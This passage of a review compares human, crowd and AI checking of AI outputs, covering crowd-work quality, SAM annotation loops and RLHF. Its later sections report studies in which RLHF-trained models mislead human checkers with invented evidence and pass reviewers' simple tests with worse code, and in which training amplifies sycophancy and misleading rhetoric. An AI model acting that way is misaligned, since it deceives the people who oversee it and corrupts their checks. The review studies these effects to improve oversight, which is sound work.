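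**Test questions** are items with known answers that the operator hides among the real ones. Suppose a worker must get at least eight of ten yes-or-no test questions right. Someone who guesses has a 5% chance of passing. An honest worker who is right 75% of the time has a 53% chance, while a worker who copies a chatbot with 88% accuracy has an 89% chance. The test therefore removes most careless workers but favors those who use chatbots. An operator could instead choose questions that popular chatbots get wrong, but honest workers often find those hard too, and the operator would need to update the list with every new model.

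**Qualification tests** before the paid work can screen out people who don't understand the task. But passing a test to get in doesn't show how well someone will do on the 300th item, so an operator also needs spot checks like those He and colleagues made.

**Repeated judgements** cancel out careless slips, but not a misunderstanding that most workers share. On Project Sidewalk, a website where volunteers mark obstacles for wheelchair users in street photographs, other volunteers vote on whether each mark is right. The most common error is to mark a private driveway as a curb ramp, and a voter who also believes that driveways count as curb ramps will approve the mark.

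Feedback during training can correct such a misunderstanding, but someone has to know the right answer soon enough to tell the worker. Experts are expensive, and feedback from other workers may pass on the same mistake.

### Feedback from a model

In *LabelAId*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to automate feedback on Project Sidewalk. Their system warns volunteers as soon as it predicts they have made a mistake. Here a model checks people's work, but the same approach could train people to check a model.

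The researchers began with eight rules of thumb. One treats a curb ramp mark in a residential area as probably wrong if it is far from an intersection, and another treats a mark as more likely to be right if the volunteer zoomed in first. A program combined the rules into rough verdicts on about 196,000 old marks, and a model was trained on those verdicts. The researchers then refined the model with marks they had checked themselves. With only 50 of these, it judged 73.3% of new marks correctly, better than standard methods trained on 1,000.

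When the model suspects a mistake, a window offers a tip and lets the volunteer keep the mark, delete it or look at common mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this with 34 people, half of whom saw the warnings. Both groups marked the same eight routes:

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Right marks | 1,347 | 1,318 |
| Wrong marks | 744 | 165 |
| Share right | 64% | 89% |
| Wrong curb ramp marks | 487 | 23 |

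The shares in the table are calculated from the totals, so people who made many marks count for more. Li and colleagues report an improvement of 19.2%. Either way, people who got warnings made about as many correct marks as those who didn't, and far fewer wrong ones. Curb ramps account for 80% of the difference, so most of the benefit may come from correcting a single misconception. One participant said a page of common mistakes had changed how they saw the task, because they had been marking driveways.

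The warnings were often wrong. Only 36% of those about obstacles and 38% of those about damaged surfaces pointed to a real mistake, compared with 88% for curb ramps. People who saw more warnings weren't more accurate, and the group with warnings improved no more than the group without them on a quiz about accessibility. The group with warnings also took 22% longer on average. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but 34 people are too few to show that warnings don't slow people down.

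The participants came from university mailing lists, earned $30 an hour and worked during supervised video calls. Crowd workers earning ten cents a task might just dismiss the warnings. The study is good evidence that timely feedback can correct a specific misunderstanding, but weak evidence about how paid crowd workers would check.

### Lay and expert checkers

A warning such as "driveways aren't curb ramps" is enough to fix one kind of error, but some knowledge takes years to learn. The rules for corporate emissions are harder to pick up than that warning, which is probably why the participants in Beck and colleagues' study missed most violations of them.

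The fact-checking study at Google DeepMind comes close to a direct comparison, because trained fact-checkers and crowd workers judged the same AI-written sentences. Individual crowd workers disagreed with the fact-checkers on about one sentence in four. But the study treated the fact-checkers' verdicts as correct, so it can't show how often the crowd workers were right and the fact-checkers wrong.

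Expertise matters less where there is no single right answer. In the data Zhang and colleagues used, two ordinary workers and two experts, all recruited on Prolific, judged every pair of AI answers. GPT-4's choices matched people's more often than two experts' choices matched each other. If experts disagree that much, hiring more of them won't settle which answer is better.

The Decoder reports in *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* (2026) that AI companies now tend to use specialized vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts. The companies seem to have decided that expertise is worth paying for. Whether it is depends on how much a missed error costs. Suppose an expert charges $2 per check and catches 85% of errors, while three crowd workers together charge 30 cents and catch 60%. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the experts catch 25 more errors for an extra $1,700,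 or $68 per additional error.

### Pay and working conditions

Good pay alone doesn't guarantee honest work. Xu and Malkin paid the equivalent of $15 an hour on both platforms and still found a tenfold difference in suspected chatbot use between them. Workers in the first Mechanical Turk study also earned about $15 an hour. None of these studies varied pay, so they can't show whether lower-paid workers would have cheated more. Bonuses for accuracy made little difference in the fact-checking study or in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

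Working conditions may matter more through their effect on who does the work. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that many people, herself included, relied on the platform as a full-time job, and that the work was typically underpaid. Such workers have good reason to hurry and to leave for anything better. Google DeepMind's fact-checking workers did better on difficult sentences in a later round, so an operator who loses experienced workers probably loses accuracy too.

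Unreliable detection can also hurt honest workers. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers, often based on writing style or speed. A rejection costs the worker the payment and lowers the approval rate they need to get more work.

### Testing a better-run crowd

To find out whether better management would reverse the poor results, researchers could have four groups check the same AI outputs:

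- crowd workers selected only by approval rate, who use their own browsers
- workers from the same pool, in supervised sessions with chatbots blocked
- workers from the same pool, in the same sessions, with training, feedback and hourly pay
- experts in the same sessions

Supervising the workers without changing anything else would show how much chatbot use affects their checking. Adding training, feedback and hourly pay would show the effect of management, and including experts would show how much further knowledge helps. Other specialists should provide the reference answers, so that the experts don't grade themselves. The researchers would also need to record how many correct outputs each group rejects, and compare the final results with those from the AI alone and from the AI with a second model as the checker.

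Detecting an increase from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught would take about 170 errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the researchers would need 3,400 outputs to get that many errors. With three crowd workers or one expert per output, they would need about 34,000 judgements.

An improvement of that size could make crowd checks raise accuracy instead of lowering it. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and the people who redo its rejected outputs are as accurate as Shi and colleagues' unaided committees. If ordinary workers catch 50% of errors and reject 5% of right outputs, their checks lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If better-managed workers catch 65% and reject 3%, their checks raise it by 0.5 points.

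## Whether human checks used as training data improve the model

Checking one output before delivery affects one user, but training the next model on that check can affect millions of later outputs, which makes useful corrections cheap. Suppose people check 100,000 outputs at ten cents each, and training on the results raises the model's accuracy by one percentage point. If the new model then produces ten million outputs, the $10,000 prevents 100,000 errors. Checking all ten million before delivery would cost $1 million. However, if most checkers make the same mistake, the model can learn it and repeat it across millions of outputs.

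### The loop in image segmentation

To segment an image is to mark exactly which pixels belong to an object. The marked area is called a mask. Meta has built three generations of its Segment Anything Model (SAM) partly by having people check and correct the masks that earlier versions drew. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe the latest version, which takes a phrase such as "yellow school bus" and masks every matching object. The training data for photographs came from a loop:

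1. One model suggests phrases for a photograph, and another draws a mask around each object that seems to match.
2. A checker accepts or rejects each mask.
3. A second checker decides whether the accepted masks cover every matching object.
4. If they don't, a person adds the missing masks and edits or removes bad ones.
5. The developers retrain SAM on the finished examples, and the new version draws the masks for the next batch.

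Suppose a photograph shows three school buses, and the model masks two of them and a yellow truck. The first checker rejects the truck's mask, the second notices that one bus has no mask, and a third person adds it. The next model then learns from a complete example.

People did less of the labeling with each generation of the model. For *Segment Anything* (2023), annotators first drew masks with the model's help, and their average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds as the model improved. They then concentrated on objects that were harder to label, and the average rose back to 34 seconds. In the last stage, the model produced 1.1 billion masks for 11 million images on its own. For video, *SAM 2* (2024) reports that annotation time fell from 37.8 seconds per frame with the first SAM and manual tools to 4.5 seconds with SAM 2.

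Meta also handed checking over to AI when developing SAM 3. People did all the checks on the first 4.3 million pairs of photographs and phrases, and Meta used their verdicts to train two AI verifiers, one for individual masks and one for completeness. Kamar and Manikonda had trained their verifier on checks of 10,000 captions, while Meta's final training stage used about ten million human-labeled examples. Once the verifiers took over, people could spend most of their time on corrections. The verifiers did all the checking for a separate dataset of 1.7 billion pairs, about 400 times as many as people checked in the first phase.

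### How much time the loop saves

Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labeling the same food and drink pictures, a subject on which they had trained neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers. The table gives seconds per pair of photograph and phrase:

| How people worked | Average | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew every mask themselves | 90 | 236 | 71 |
| Started from the model's masks | 86 | 205 | 70 |
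| Checked and corrected in separate steps | 50 | 207 | 30 |
| Corrected only, after AI verifiers had checked | 23 | 152 | 6 |

Giving people the model's masks saved only four seconds on average. Dividing the job into separate steps saved another 36 seconds, and the AI verifiers saved 27 more. These averages depend on the mix of items, and 88.5% of the phrases named something that wasn't in the photograph. When the object was present, the AI verifiers cut the time by about a quarter, so an operator whose outputs mostly need correction would save less time.

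In other projects, the time saved depended heavily on the images. In *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024), SAM cut labeling time by about 94% for images with clear outlines and high contrast, but by 33% for chest X-rays. In *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026), an expert marked avalanches on radar images 60% faster with a version of SAM. *SurgSLOT* (2025) used a similar loop for videos of surgery and raised output from 3 to 26 masks per minute.

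Help from a model can also slow people down. Annotators took 40% longer on each pair of video and phrase when Carion and colleagues gave them ready-made masks than when they started from nothing. They also marked 9% more objects, probably because the masks drew their attention to things they would have missed.

### Whether the labels stay good

Faster labeling helps only if the masks people approve are still good. *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022) reports a test in which a trained annotator labeled the same 50 kitchen images twice, once with AI tools and once without. The tools cut the time per object from 50.5 to 37.5 seconds. Agreement with the published masks, measured as the shared area divided by the total area that either mask covers, was 90.1% with the tools and 89.9% without. There was no sign that the tools made the masks worse, but the test involved only one person and 50 images.

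To test the AI verifiers, Carion and colleagues took items that several people had checked. They set one person's verdict aside, used the majority of the others as the reference answer, and scored both that person and the AI against it:

| Check | One person | AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mask good? | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Are all the objects marked? | 81.8% | 81.1% |

The AI verifiers therefore predicted the majority about as well as another person did. This doesn't show that they were right as often, because any mistake most people made counted as correct. People also disagreed with the majority on about a quarter of the masks, which suggests many verdicts were matters of judgement, such as whether a mask of a mirror should include the frame.

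### Whether the model gets better

Carion and colleagues trained small versions of SAM 3 on different data and scored them on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines how well a model recognizes that an object is present with how closely its masks match the reference masks.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing public datasets | 23.7 |
| The same, plus data that only AI checked | 32.8 |
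| Public datasets, plus data from the loop with people | 45.5 |
| All three | 47.4 |
| People doing the same task | 70.8 |

The data from the loop with people helped most. Adding 1% of it raised the score from 23.7 to 34.0, a bigger gain than all the AI-checked data in the experiment gave. The gains then shrank quickly, and going from 20% to 100% added only 3.3 points. But AI verifiers had also checked much of this data, and it resembled the test pictures more closely than the AI-checked set did, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from the human checks.

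A second experiment comes closer to testing whether human checks help. Carion and colleagues kept food and drink out of the training data for both SAM 3 and its AI verifiers. They then trained the model further on new food pictures whose masks were unchecked, checked by AI, or checked and corrected by people. Unchecked masks helped a little. AI-checked masks helped almost as much as human-checked ones and caught up as the amount of data grew.

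That result held when half of the training data came from the earlier, general collection. Without that collection, all three versions did worse and the one trained on human-checked data led by more, mainly because nobody had added missing objects to the AI-checked set. This suggests that people's corrections were probably more useful than their verdicts in this case.

The experiment shows that people don't need to repeat all the checks for each new subject. The AI verifier for individual masks usually matched people on new subjects immediately, while the completeness verifier needed a few thousand new human-labeled examples. The experiment doesn't show that Meta could have managed without human verdicts, because both verifiers had learned from people's verdicts on other subjects.

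The AI verifiers, trained on verdicts that people gave to build a training set, can also check masks before users receive them. They raised the full SAM 3 model's score from 54.0 to 62.3 when applied to its output, compared with 72.8 for people on the public version of the test.

### How comparisons train a language model

A chatbot's answer has no outline to correct, so developers often show people two answers and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these choices train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted choice:

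*chance that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can score millions of answers that no person sees. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

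### Asking people only about doubtful comparisons

Since a model can make the easy comparisons, people may only need to make the hard ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a method that resembles routing by confidence, but it looks for doubtful training labels instead of doubtful answers:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model learns from these choices.
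3. The program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's choice.
4. Where the reward model clearly contradicts the choice, the program reverses it. People judge the doubtful pairs next to these in the ranking.
5. A new reward model learns from the human choices, each counted four times, and from the pairs on which the old reward model and GPT-4o clearly agreed. The process then repeats.

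The researchers used two datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries of Reddit posts. With human labels for 6% of the 161,000 chatbot pairs, or about 9,700 judgements, the reward model's accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own choices. For the summaries, using 7% of the human labels raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

They then trained a small language model on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the same model before this training. The table shows how often the trained model won:

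| Who chose the better answer | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People, with many labels reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| People, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The method beat even a full set of human labels, but the study used labels already in the datasets instead of collecting new judgements. The researchers had first reversed 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. They reversed a label where the prediction of a reward model trained on all the human labels differed from the recorded choice, because they believed many of those choices were mistakes. The accuracy figures also use the changed labels as reference answers.

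The last row of the table uses people's original choices as labels. These labels beat GPT-4o's by only 1.8 points on chatbot answers and 0.2 on summaries, and with 4,000 test items both differences could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that selection saves effort when the human labels are reliable, but it doesn't show that a real crowd would supply such labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also note that human mistakes get mixed up with the hard pairs their method selects. A crowd might do worst on the pairs where the method counts each answer four times.

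Human labels added something that the models couldn't supply themselves. In a version that started with the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on chatbot answers only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while five rounds with them raised it to 87.7%. But accuracy reached only 75.8% with the same amount of human work when the researchers didn't count the human labels more than once or leave out doubtful machine labels.

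### Random and systematic mistakes

Training can work even with many careless checkers if their mistakes are random. Suppose one style of answer is better than another, and checkers choose it 80% of the time because they sometimes click the wrong button. The reward model will underestimate how much better that style is but will still rank it higher, and more comparisons will make the ranking more certain.

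Now suppose that checkers rarely look up quotations, so 60% of them prefer a wrong answer with an invented quotation to a right answer without one. Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it makes systematic mistakes like this one worse, because the reward model learns to score invented quotations highly more consistently.

How common a flaw becomes also depends on the type of training. SAM learns to copy the masks that people accepted or drew. If annotators always leave out the frames of mirrors, the next version will probably leave them out about as often. In RLHF, a chatbot produces many different answers, and training favors those that score highest. A flaw that is rare in the original answers can become common if the reward model gives it high scores.

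Training a model on human checks can raise approval without improving accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and checkers approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64% of all answers. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that checkers approve 65% of those, total approval rises to 74%. A developer who looks only at approval would see an improvement of ten percentage points, although the model is still right 60% of the time.

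### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this effect in an experiment with two small models that are now several generations old. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other wrote short programs. The researchers used three rewards:

- For the passages, one reward model had learned from human judgements of similar arguments.
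- Another had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers.
- For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest of the available tests. This imitated human reviewers, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then had people judge outputs that each model had produced before and after training, without telling them which version had produced each one. The 35 people who judged the answers came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

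The models' accuracy barely changed, but approval rose with all three rewards. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

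After training, the model's wrong arguments were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests.

The time limits probably made this easier. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal speed, so people with three minutes had to skim. Paid crowd workers are often in a similar hurry, but the experiment doesn't show how careful experts would do.

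The more serious objection is that the training was faulty. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs made the setup unrealistic and unusually likely to reward tricks. They reran only one of the experiments with the problems corrected, and found no support for the original claims. The other results may still hold, but it would be unwise to rely on the table's figures as estimates of what normal RLHF does.

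Some newer work is consistent with the original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the number of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80% of all answers. In a marketplace scenario, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and statements that are true but misleading. These results are evidence that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, but they don't show how often checkers approve wrong answers.

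### Keeping approval tied to accuracy

When a program can test a model's answers, developers can reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy rose, and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. Few developers would need human checks for such tasks, though, because the program already tests the answers. People are most useful where no automatic test exists, and for those tasks developers have to improve the human checks.

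Developers can give the people comparing answers more time, evidence they can trace, or a critic's comments. They can also check the reward model for bias before using it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how people's comparisons can bias a reward model toward answers that agree with the user, how training then passes that bias to the chatbot, and ways to detect and reduce it. For example, a developer could test the reward model on pairs in which the agreeable answer is wrong, and collect more careful judgements if it scores that answer higher.

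Neither remedy removes the need for independent reference answers. If the same kind of checker labels the training data and grades the finished model, any mistake those checkers share raises the model's score at both stages. Testing the model on a small set of questions that experts have answered without a time limit would show whether its accuracy had risen along with the checkers' approval.

### Human, AI and mixed checks compared

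To find out whether human checks improve a current model, researchers could train copies of it on the same outputs, with a different kind of check for each copy:

- no check
- people, who don't see any AI verdict
- an AI verifier
- an AI verifier, with people on the items where it is least certain
- an AI verifier, with people on the same number of random items

The AI verifier should not be trained on human verdicts about this task. Otherwise it would pass on people's knowledge, as Meta's verifiers probably did with food pictures, and the comparison would understate what people contribute. A sixth copy could use a verifier trained on a few thousand human verdicts, to show whether people need to do more than that. The researchers should also compare the copies at equal cost, since one human check costs as much as many AI checks.

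Experts who had no part in the training would write the reference answers. New checkers, working under the usual time limits, would also judge each copy's answers, so that the researchers could compare approval with accuracy. The experiment should run for several rounds of training, because a small bias in the first round may grow as each model produces the material for the next.

If only one of the two copies answers correctly on 10% of questions, testing them on about 2,000 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy. But two training runs on the same data can also produce models whose accuracy differs by a point or two, so the researchers would have to train each copy several times.
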